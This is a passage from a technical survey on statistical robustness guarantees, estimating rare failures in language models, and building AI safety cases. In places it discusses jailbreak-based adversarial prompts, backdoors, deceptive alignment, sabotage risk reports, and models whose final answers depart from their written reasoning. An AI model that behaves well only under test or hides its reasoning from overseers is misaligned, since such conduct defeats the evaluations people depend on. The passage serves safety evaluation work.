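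## Guarantees about inputs drawn from a distribution

A distribution-relative guarantee limits how often a property fails on inputs drawn from a stated distribution 𝒟, rather than requiring the property to hold for every input. This avoids having to define which inputs are meaningful and which are noise, but it requires a source of examples that resemble the inputs the model will receive.

For robustness, the number to limit is the robustness risk. In their work on certifying global robustness, Li and colleagues define it as

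R = Pr(an input x drawn from 𝒟 has some x′ within ε of it that gets a different answer).

The input x is drawn at random, but x′ is the worst case within ε of x. A stricter version of the definition also requires the answer at x′ to match the true class of x. The risk is then the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong, plus the share it gets right that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 2% of inputs, and another 5% are classified correctly but lie within ε of the boundary, the risk is 7%.

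### Counting failures in a sample

A tester can estimate the risk by drawing n inputs independently and running a local robustness check on each. Let p be the true risk and p̂ the share of draws that fail. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ η) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nη²).

To keep the right-hand side at or below δ, the tester needs n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2η²). An estimate within one percentage point (η = 0.01) at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires 18,445 draws.

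A much smaller sample is enough if the tester finds no failures. When the true risk is p, the chance of n draws without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This upper limit falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. Any risk above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure with a probability of at least 95%, so 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound on the risk. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

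| η | Draws to estimate the risk within η | Clean draws to show the risk is below η |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,445 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1.8 million | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 184 million | 30,000 |
| One in a billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3 billion |

Neither formula contains the number of pixels or the size of the network. Both require independent draws from 𝒟, and a developer who retrains the network on the failures must draw a new sample before testing again. The result also depends on the local check. If the tester uses an attack instead of a sound verifier, an input counts as robust whenever the attack finds no adversarial example, so the estimated failure rate can be too low.

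### Choosing the distribution

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced probabilistic robustness over a whole input distribution. *PROVEN* (2018) had already offered probabilistic certificates, but only for random noise around one given input. Mangal and colleagues considered global robustness too strong for practical networks to satisfy, and local robustness silent about inputs that nobody had listed. Their definition requires

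Pr(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − η,

where x and x′ are both drawn from 𝒟 and k limits how fast the output may change. To check it, they propose running two copies of the network side by side and computing a set that contains every pair of inputs that could break the limit. Sampling inside that set then estimates how much probability the real violations have. The 2019 paper describes this method without testing it.

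*Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* argues that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. It adds that because training is a random process, a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input in its domain.

Drawing both inputs from 𝒟 works poorly for images because two photographs taken independently are almost never within a few brightness levels of each other, so a sampler would discard nearly every pair. An adversarial image is also so unlikely under 𝒟 that it would barely affect the result. Mangal and colleagues accept this because they intend the definition for settings without attackers. The robustness risk avoids the problem because only x has to come from 𝒟.

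The definition still requires a choice of distribution 𝒟. Li and colleagues reject uniform sampling. They also reject sampling from the regions that the network assigns to each class, because these regions can cross the true boundaries between classes. They want a distribution that concentrates on meaningful inputs, stays away from true boundaries and can be sampled efficiently, and they propose probabilistic programs for this purpose. Keeping away from true boundaries lets a perfect classifier reach a risk of zero, but it also excludes ambiguous characters that people write, such as a 4 that is almost a 9.

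One test of the idea used a classifier of handwritten characters and an existing program that draws new characters in 50 classes. A character counts as a failure only if more than a share t of random changes within the permitted radius alter the classifier's answer, so a character can pass even if a few changes alter it. When t = 10⁻¹⁵, the threshold is too small to check by trying random changes one at a time.

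Multilevel splitting makes the measurement possible by breaking one very rare event into a chain of common ones. The software starts with 200 random changes and keeps the 10% that bring the classifier closest to a mistake. It makes new variants of those, again keeps the closest 10%, and repeats until the classifier's answer changes. If that takes 15 rounds, the estimated probability of a mistake is 0.1¹⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. Because this is slow, Li and colleagues ran it on only 60 characters, then fitted a line that predicts the result from a quick calculation and used that line for 740 more. The whole run took under two hours.

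The classifier failed on 5% of characters at t = 10⁻⁵, on 13.6% at 10⁻¹⁰ and on 26.5% at 10⁻¹⁵. Direct sampling with 100,000 changes per character found no failures at the two smaller tolerances. The results rely on the fitted line, so they are estimates, not proved bounds. Tolerating a share t of failing changes makes sense only if the changes are random. An attacker needs just one change that works, so the relevant value is then t = 0, where the failure rate could be higher.

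### One sample for every threshold

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, apply sampling to the definition with a confidence threshold. They replace "every input with confidence of at least τ is robust at radius ε" with

Pr(rob(x) < ε, given that conf(x) ≥ τ) < a small number,

where rob(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different answer. The procedure has four steps:

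1. Draw a large sample of inputs from 𝒟.
2. For each input, measure rob(x) with a verifier or an attack, and record conf(x).
3. Plot each input as a point in a plane with these two values as coordinates.
4. Choose any ε and τ. The failures are the points with rob(x) < ε and conf(x) ≥ τ, which form a corner-shaped region of the plane. If the region contains no sampled point, conclude that its probability is below η.

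The last step is valid if the sample is an epsilon-net, meaning it has at least one point in every corner region whose probability is η or more. (The epsilon in the name is this probability, written η here because ε already stands for the radius.) The number of draws needed depends on how flexible the regions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset.

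These corner regions have VC dimension 2. Two points can be arranged so that, for each subset of them, some region contains exactly that subset. This is impossible with three points, because any region that contains both the point with the largest rob(x) and the point with the smallest confidence also contains the third. If one point has both extremes, any region that contains it also contains the other two.

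The input dimension drops out because the procedure reduces every input, whether it has 784 values or 150,528, to one point in a plane. The classifier's size and number of classes drop out for the same reason, although they still affect how long each local check takes. A sample of size s is a net with probability at least 1 − δ′ if

s ≥ (2 / (η ln 2)) · (ln(1/δ′) + d · ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sη/8))),

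where d is the VC dimension. With η = 0.0001, d = 2 and δ′ = 0.005, this gives 989,534 draws. A tester who fixed ε and τ in advance would need only about 53,000 clean draws for the same assurance. The larger sample covers all values of ε and τ at once, so the tester can choose them after seeing the results.

A region can also be improbable because the network's confidence rarely reaches τ, which would make the guarantee vacuous. To rule this out, Blohm and colleagues use the same sample to check that confidence reaches τ with probability at least p_min. The share of confident inputs that are not robust is then below η/p_min. With η = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, this bound is 1%, and it holds with 99% statistical confidence.

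They ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks for digits and small colour photographs. The largest network had about 9.5 million parameters, far more than TwoSafe can handle. They then compared each bound with 10,000 test images that the procedure had not used. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of the 230 runs. These included 78 of the 80 runs that measured robustness with a sound verifier and allowed failure rates of up to 5%, and 133 of the 150 runs that used an attack and almost a million draws, with a limit of 1%.

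Most of the 19 exceptions came from particular portions of the data, and the highest failure rate reported was 1.7% where the guarantee allowed 1%. Outside those portions, Blohm and colleagues count 5 exceptions in 180 runs, or 2.8%. The theory permits exceptions in 1% of runs, but it assumes independent draws from the true distribution, which these experiments lacked. No standard dataset of digits contains a million unused images, so Blohm and colleagues held back a fifth of the training set and added random noise to those 10,000 images, making about 100 draws from each. Adding noise does not supply kinds of images that are missing from the originals.

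*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) groups this method with others that replace a guarantee for each input with one that holds on average over inputs. A person whose photograph is being classified learns that the classifier is usually robust on such photographs, but theirs may be an exception.

### When the inputs change

Deployed systems rarely receive inputs from exactly the distribution their developers tested. Blohm and colleagues prove how much their guarantee weakens when the test sample comes from 𝒟′ but the model is used on 𝒟. They measure the gap between the two distributions by total variation distance, written Λ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. If 0.1% of the photographs a car takes show snow, and the test distribution has no snow but is otherwise the same, Λ is about 0.001.

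The new bound is

(η + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

In the worst case, all of the new probability falls on confident failures, which adds Λ to the numerator. Confidence may also reach τ less often under the new distribution than under the old one, which subtracts Λ from the denominator. With η = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, a shift of 0.001 gives 0.0011/0.009, so the bound rises from 1% to about 12%. At a shift of 0.00495, the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

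The noisy images in the experiments show how demanding this is. A clean digit has hundreds of background pixels that are exactly black, and added noise changes many of them, so the sets of noisy and clean images barely overlap. Their total variation distance is close to 1, so the theorem offers no guarantee about clean digits. Yet the bounds usually held on clean test images, which is experimental evidence that the method tolerates this kind of shift.

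The proof suggests why. It depends only on the two plotted values, and two distributions can differ completely in their pixels while producing similar points in the plane. To compare the test sample's points with those from recent deployment inputs, a developer would have to run the local check on the deployment inputs. The developer could then use the results to compute a new certificate, though it would still describe only past inputs.

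### Bounding a language model's replies

Language models add another source of chance, because one prompt can produce many different replies. The verifier in *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a reply to a given prompt satisfies a rule, such as "contains no address from this list", instead of sampling replies. A fixed program checks whether a reply satisfies the rule.

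BEAVER records the replies in a token trie, a tree in which every branch adds one token. The root is the empty reply. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model's reply begins with those tokens. At any moment, each end of the tree is a finished reply that satisfies the rule, a finished reply that breaks it, or an unfinished one. The bounds are

- lower bound = total probability of the finished replies that satisfy the rule;
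- upper bound = the lower bound plus the total probability of everything unfinished.

Suppose the finished replies found so far that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.55, and those that break it have a total of 0.25. Unfinished replies account for the other 0.20, so the true probability of obeying the rule is between 0.55 and 0.75. Each further run of the model extends one unfinished reply by every possible next token, so the interval can only shrink, and it is valid whenever the user stops. BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished reply, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves all replies above a given probability in fewer runs.

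A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound is below 0.9, which proves that the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time. It counts as safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and as open if neither condition holds. On a test for toxic text, the verifier classed 54 of 300 prompts as risky for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 142 as safe, which left 104 open. Across all five models on this test, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier based on sampling, because sampling spends compute on the same likely replies repeatedly.

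A "safe" prompt may still lead to a reply that breaks the rule one time in ten. The replies in these tests were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, and the computation needed grows quickly with length. To save memory, the software also sets aside unlikely tokens, up to 1% of the probability at each step, and counts them as unresolved. These settings suit failures that happen in a few percent of replies, but are far too coarse for failures that happen once in a million. The method needs the model's full token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models.

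### Distributions of prompts

To make a claim about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on a random sample of them. For each of three tasks, they drew 300 prompts by pairing ordinary requests with adversarial instructions based on known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They then used the number of risky prompts in the sample to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion.

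For the privacy task, the prompts listed names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, then gave another name. A reply broke the rule if it contained any Enron address on the benchmark's list. At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of the five models tested. The introduction to *BEAVER* gives this figure for all three tasks, but the detailed results give lower figures for the other two, at least 27% for insecure code and at least 14% for toxic text with the smallest Qwen3 model. For three other models, at least 83% of the toxicity contexts were risky.

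Open prompts are counted as not risky here, so the figures can understate the danger but not exaggerate it. Someone arguing that a model is safe would have to count open prompts as risky. For the small Qwen3 model on toxic text, 158 of 300 sampled prompts, or 53%, were not proved safe.

BEAVER requires a distribution of prompts but provides no general way to write one down. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this. A Lumos program picks connected items at random from a graph and inserts them into a template. With a medical graph, it might pick a drug, a disease the drug treats and a disease that makes the drug dangerous, then ask which drug treats the first disease but must not be given to patients with the second. The program sends each prompt to the model, has a separate judge score the reply, and computes a confidence interval from the scores.

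Members of the same group earlier used a separate certification procedure for each property. To certify fairness, for example, they created pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's gender or race. They made a random prefix by mixing extra instructions into a known jailbreak, put it before both prompts in a pair, and tested whether the replies differed in meaning. Chaudhary and colleagues show that short Lumos programs can reproduce this test and others for medical questions and long conversations. Someone who disputes a certificate can then read the program to see which prompts it covers.

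Lumos reports that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time for right turns in the rain. It also used BEAVER to check each prompt and found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under adversarial prompts. This figure is compatible with BEAVER's 42%, since both are lower limits and each applies only to its own distribution of prompts.

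Lumos usually takes one reply per prompt and treats the model as a black box, so it also works for commercial models that BEAVER cannot analyse. But its certificate depends on chance in the replies as well as in the prompts. Both methods rely on their judges, so if a judge misses a third of harmful replies, the interval describes only the harm it detects.

### Failures too rare to sample

A model that answers a billion prompts a day will fail about once a day if its failure rate is one in a billion. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about three billion tests without a failure, by the rule of three, and each reply must be judged reliably. Researchers have tried to use far fewer tests, either by extrapolating from a small sample or by deliberately making failures more common.

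Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take the first approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt that never produced a harmful reply in testing may still have a small probability of producing one, which they call its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each test prompt and track how the highest value grows with the number of prompts. In theory, and approximately in their data, the logarithm of the highest value shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold.

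Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, with a tenfold increase in prompts. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the forecast probability is about one in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 (an exponent of 2.67) and about one in 60 for the worst in 100,000 (an exponent of 1.78). In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test sample and extends it.

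Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. If these figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

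Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key term, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts have no confidence level, and the method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, work with a simpler failure, in which a model's most likely next token is one particular token. They compare two kinds of estimate:

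- Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, chosen so that the failure is common, and multiplies each failure found by the ratio of the prompt's original probability to its new one.
- Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to numbers inside the network and calculates how often they would reach values that cause the failure, even if no sampled prompt did.

Both methods beat ordinary sampling on small models, and importance sampling did better. Wu and Hilton also discuss using the estimates in training. Adversarial training corrects failures that a search has found, but a developer who could estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example could train the model to lower that probability. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the researchers' organisation, ARC, says it hopes this could help against deceptive alignment, in which a model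 behaves well in tests but would act harmfully in rare situations.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied failures with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in the same one-, two- and four-layer test models. For the rarest failures, importance sampling often found no examples, so its estimate was exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. They had obtained those probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution, and a one-in-a-billion failure would appear only about four times in that many prompts.

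The main extrapolation method gave nonzero estimates, but they tended to be too high, especially for the rarest failures. Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting, which Li and colleagues had used on images, to the numbers inside the network. Their estimates were less biased but varied more. If missing a failure is much worse than a false alarm, the extrapolation method still scores better because it overestimates.

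More recent methods can estimate the chance of a harmful reply from full-sized models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) fixes one prompt, draws replies from an altered version of the model that often produces harmful ones, and reweights them to correct for the alteration. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial replies that seem more likely to become harmful, judging by the model's internal representations.

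Only some of these estimates are correct on average, and none comes with a useful upper bound. If importance sampling misses one kind of failure, the estimate excludes it, and the omission can't be detected from the data. A low estimate is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have found the failures that exist.

### Attackers do not draw at random

All these bounds apply to inputs drawn at random, but an attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail and sends those. An undetectable backdoor is the extreme case, because no realistic sample would contain its trigger. The robustness risk accounts for an attacker who alters a randomly drawn photograph, but not one who also chooses the photograph.

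A tester can respond by sampling attacks instead of ordinary inputs, as Wadhwa and colleagues do with their adversarial prompts. This works well for showing that a model is unsafe. If at least 42% of listed attacks succeed, an attacker can use one of them. Showing that a model is safe is harder. If none of 300 attacks works, the rule of three limits the success rate to about 1% for that distribution of attacks. An attacker who then draws another 300 from it could still have up to a 95% chance of succeeding. A test in which n attacks all fail therefore offers little protection against someone who can make n attempts, and attackers can also invent methods that were not in the distribution.

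Another response is to require the bound to hold for every distribution close to the tested one, including those an attacker has influenced, as the shift theorem does. If attackers send at most one input in 1,000 and the rest of the traffic is unchanged, Λ is at most 0.001 and the 12% bound from the earlier example applies. But the bound limits failures as a share of all confident inputs, and it can hold even if every attacker input succeeds. On a website that receives a million images a day, that could mean 1,000 successful attacks daily. This may be acceptable for a spam filter, where the harm grows with the number of failures, but not for a system in which one successful attack would be a disaster.

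"Close" can also mean that no input becomes more than C times as likely as it was in testing. A failure rate of η then rises to at most Cη. If C is 1,000, for example, a failure rate of one in a billion rises to at most one in a million. This definition suits changes in what ordinary users ask, and it makes estimates of very small failure probabilities useful even when nobody expects an attack. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who sends the same prompt every time, because that prompt's likelihood rises by more than any reasonable C.

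## What each guarantee can support in a safety case

Developers use a safety case to argue that a model is safe enough to release. If they rely on a bound on how often the model fails, they also have to argue that the bound applies to the way people will use the model and that the failures it still permits are acceptable.

### How a safety case is built

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) analyses part of a safety case about hacking. Its main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it: even without safeguards, the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods, and it poses no risk of novel attacks. Evidence such as test results supports these two claims, together with arguments for why that evidence is enough.

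A defeater is a specific reason to doubt any part of the case. For instance, skilled attackers might get more out of the model than the testers did. Developers try to remove defeaters by changing the system or the argument, and then have to justify accepting whatever doubt remains.

Feakins and colleagues object that the template for this case backs the claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. A developer could easily make the same mistake with a formal proof. The proof is evidence, but the developer still has to explain why the proved property makes the system safe.

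The standard definition of a safety case, which Feakins and colleagues quote, ends with the words "in a given operating environment". A developer therefore has to show that the environment described in the case is the real one, but not that the model is safe on every conceivable input. That environment includes the people who read the model's answers and the tools the model can use, so a proof over every possible input covers only part of the environment.

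A model released in two configurations can need two safety cases. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and is available only to a few trusted partners. Tests of Fable 5's safeguards are not evidence about Mythos 5, so the safety case for Mythos 5 has to rest partly on who gets access.

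### What each guarantee contributes

Suppose a bank's chatbot must never reveal another customer's account number. Engineers could add a program that deletes every such number from its replies, and prove that no prompt can produce a reply containing one. This whole-domain guarantee covers gibberish and deliberate attacks, but if the program looks only for digits, the chatbot could still reveal a number by spelling it out in words.

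The engineers could instead replace free text with a menu and check the model's reply to every possible selection. This domain-relative guarantee covers only menu selections, so it does not protect customers if an old phone app still sends free text to the same model.

The engineers could also test three million ordinary conversations. If they found no leaks, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million such conversations leaks a number. The safety case would then need evidence that future conversations will resemble the sample and that the engineers would have noticed a leak.

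| Guarantee | Claim it supports | What the developer must argue separately | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-domain | No input makes this component break the rule | The rule captures the harm, and every request passes through the component | A harmful output that the rule permits, or a route around the component |
| Domain-relative | The component never breaks the rule on inputs in S | S contains the inputs that matter, and the system does not act on others without protection | A real input outside S that the system treats as normal |
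| Distribution-relative | Under the stated pattern of use, failures are rarer than η | Real use resembles the test, and the test detects failures | A change in use, an attacker who chooses the inputs, or failures that the test misses |

In practice, inputs sometimes bypass a safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Even a perfect proof about the filters would not have revealed this, because the chats never went through them.

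### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a chatbot receives a billion prompts a day, and testing has shown that at most one ordinary prompt in a million leads to a harmful reply. Suppose also that attackers send one prompt in 10,000, and the developer can show only that at most 10% of their prompts succeed.

Ordinary use then causes up to about 1,000 failures a day. Attackers send 100,000 prompts and cause up to 10,000 failures. The table shows how these limits change when one assumption changes.

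| Assumption changed | Ordinary failures | Successful attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| At most one ordinary prompt in a billion fails | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| At most 1% of attacks succeed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attackers send one prompt in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| No prompt has more than a one-in-a-million chance of failure | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

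Tightening the ordinary bound to one in a billion would take about 1,000 times as many tests and lower the total by only 9%. More ordinary sampling cannot bring the total below 10,000, because it provides no information about attacks.

The attackers' share is also hard to predict, since people who find a working attack are likely to use it more. The main advantage of a whole-domain guarantee is that the limit no longer depends on who sends the prompts, as the last row of the table shows. Existing methods can offer such a limit only for narrow rules or under strong assumptions, such as that most models in a group are safe.

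Evidence about attackers' success usually comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a bounty programme that pays people for finding jailbreaks. In October 2026 the company reported that it had met its goal of having an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. It had set this goal because it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than the programme could simulate. A 10% success rate among testers is an upper bound on real attackers' success rate only if those attackers are no better than the testers.

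### When a rate is the wrong measure

Counting failures is useful when their harms add up. If each failure is a rude reply that costs the company a $1 refund, the limit of 11,000 failures caps the daily loss at $11,000. If each failure exposes someone's bank details and costs $1,000, the daily loss is at most $11 million. The cost can also depend on who receives the reply. If a successful attack costs $1,000 and an ordinary failure costs $1, attacks cost at most $10 million a day and ordinary failures at most $1,000.

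The number of successful attacks matters much less when one is enough. Someone who obtains working instructions for a biological weapon can keep and share them, so it makes little difference whether the model provides them once or 10,000 times. The important number is the probability that a capable attacker ever succeeds.

If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times succeeds at least once with probability

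1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%.

With a 1% chance per attempt, the probability is 39%, and with a 0.1% chance, it is 5%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that one attack in 1,000 works every time, in which case anyone who finds it can repeat it and share it.

For such harms, a safety case needs either a claim about every attack within an adversary's means or evidence that a successful attack would not lead to disaster, for example because the attacker would still lack the necessary materials or laboratory skills. A low average failure rate does not establish either of these.

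### How much confidence a proof adds

Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and assessing how much to trust them. They distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for that claim. For example, a weather forecaster may predict a sunny day and be right about such predictions 19 times out of 20.

The same distinction applies to sampling. A test may show with 95% confidence that ordinary failures are rarer than one in a million, but the 95% accounts only for chance in which inputs were sampled, not for uncertainty about whether the sample resembles real use. A developer could therefore be much less than 95% confident in the safety case as a whole.

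To see how doubts accumulate, Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the hacking case with seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. Multiplying the seven confidences gives

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952,

and adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives nearly the same result, a total doubt of 4.9%.

If a developer replaced one component with a proof that left no doubt, the other six would still need about 99.1% confidence each. If the developer were only 80% confident that the test inputs resembled real ones, confidence in the whole fragment could not exceed 80%, however many other components had proofs.

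Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, and they note that several different arguments for the same claim could give higher confidence. If two independent arguments each had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. A proof and a test reduce the risk by less than this if both rely on the same mistaken description of users.

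They recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. They also tried using language models instead of an expert panel to estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

### What developers' risk reports rest on

Anthropic (2025) concluded in a pilot report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4's misaligned actions, meaning harmful actions its developers did not intend, was low. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion but disagreed with some of the reasoning.

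Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rests on numbered claims. One draws on experience with earlier models and on what training rewards, and another on tests of the model's behaviour before release. A third is that the model could not undermine those tests, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks. That last reason becomes weaker as models improve. For the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines how well the model can keep secrets and reason without writing its reasoning down.

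METR (2026) found the evidence in the sabotage report generally clear, but in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

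OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse after release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

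These documents rely on tests, monitoring and experience, and I see no sign in them of a formal guarantee about a model's behaviour over a set of inputs. Their conclusions are also mostly words such as "low", which a reader cannot use in a calculation like the one about a billion prompts.

Formal bounds could still help check some of the evidence. Developers often judge a model partly by its written reasoning, but that reasoning is useful only if the model's answers follow from it. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether they do in two reasoning models, by sampling the models' reasoning and then bounding the probability of an unsafe answer. In some cases the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security rules, so someone who read only the reasoning would have seen no violation. For 22% of these cases in one model and 49% in the other, the final answer provably had more than a 10% chance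 of breaking the rules.

### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins, use it to identify hazards and change the design, and maintain it until they retire the system. In much of the AI literature, researchers instead test a finished model and argue that it is safe because the tests found no serious problem.

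They compare this with aviation. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. A document that merely approves a finished system can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that does not reduce risk.

A proof about a finished network is also open to this objection, because it comes after the main design decisions. The objection is weaker when engineers choose a design because they can verify it, as with networks trained to abstain or controllers with safety certificates. Attempting a proof can then reveal a hazard while there is still time to change the design.

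OpenAI's guidelines partly address the problem of timing by calling for safety documentation before a major training run starts or continues. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new finding could invalidate the case, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected runs. These rules give people a chance to find defeaters and act on them, but do not show how strong the underlying evidence is.

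### The case for stronger proofs

Some researchers want safety cases to rest on proofs about what an AI system will do to the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that each have three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

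Suppose a warehouse robot must never hit a person. The world model could allow people to move in any direction at up to 13 metres per second, which is faster than anyone can run. The specification would forbid contact while the robot is moving, and the verifier would try to prove that the controller always stops in time. Real people on foot move in fewer ways than the model permits, so a proof would cover them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of over-approximation where it is feasible. They require the world model to include every effect relevant to the specification, but it need not be complete.

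Robustness guarantees are only about a network's output, while the warehouse specification directly describes the harm to prevent. A proof would also cover situations that nobody had tested.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with formal verification, someone still has to show that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. He would rather researchers put the effort into threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why.

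Andrew Dickson makes a related objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Structural engineers use models to estimate how much force a bridge can withstand, but Dickson notes that guaranteed safe AI aims for much stronger conclusions than those models provide. He adds that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules from which to prove such conclusions.

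A defender replied in a comment on Dickson's essay that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. This is persuasive for machines like the warehouse robot. The defender also argued that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday life. That argument is weaker, because someone can know the laws without knowing the exact state of a living cell or having a practical way to compute its behaviour.

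Human behaviour is harder still to model. A questioner in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If a world model allowed that a reader might do anything after reading any text, no chatbot reply would count as safe. A narrower model could omit the kind of manipulation the guarantee is supposed to rule out.

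Even simple specifications can be mistranslated into formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of methods for specifying and enforcing rules for AI agents. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of ordinary task descriptions only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time when translating them into a formal planning language. A verifier could then prove that a plan satisfies a rule nobody intended. Stronger models may translate better, but someone still has to check that the formal rule means what people wanted.

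In another study in the review, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often found other unsafe routes to the same goal. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the review's main findings as very low, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow areas.

The critics are right that developers who offer a proof must still defend its world model and specification, but developers who rely on tests also make assumptions about the world. Writing those assumptions down formally lets reviewers see exactly what they are disputing. This helps most when the relevant effects are physical and limited, as in the warehouse, and least when the harm depends on how a person responds to a text.

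### Released weights

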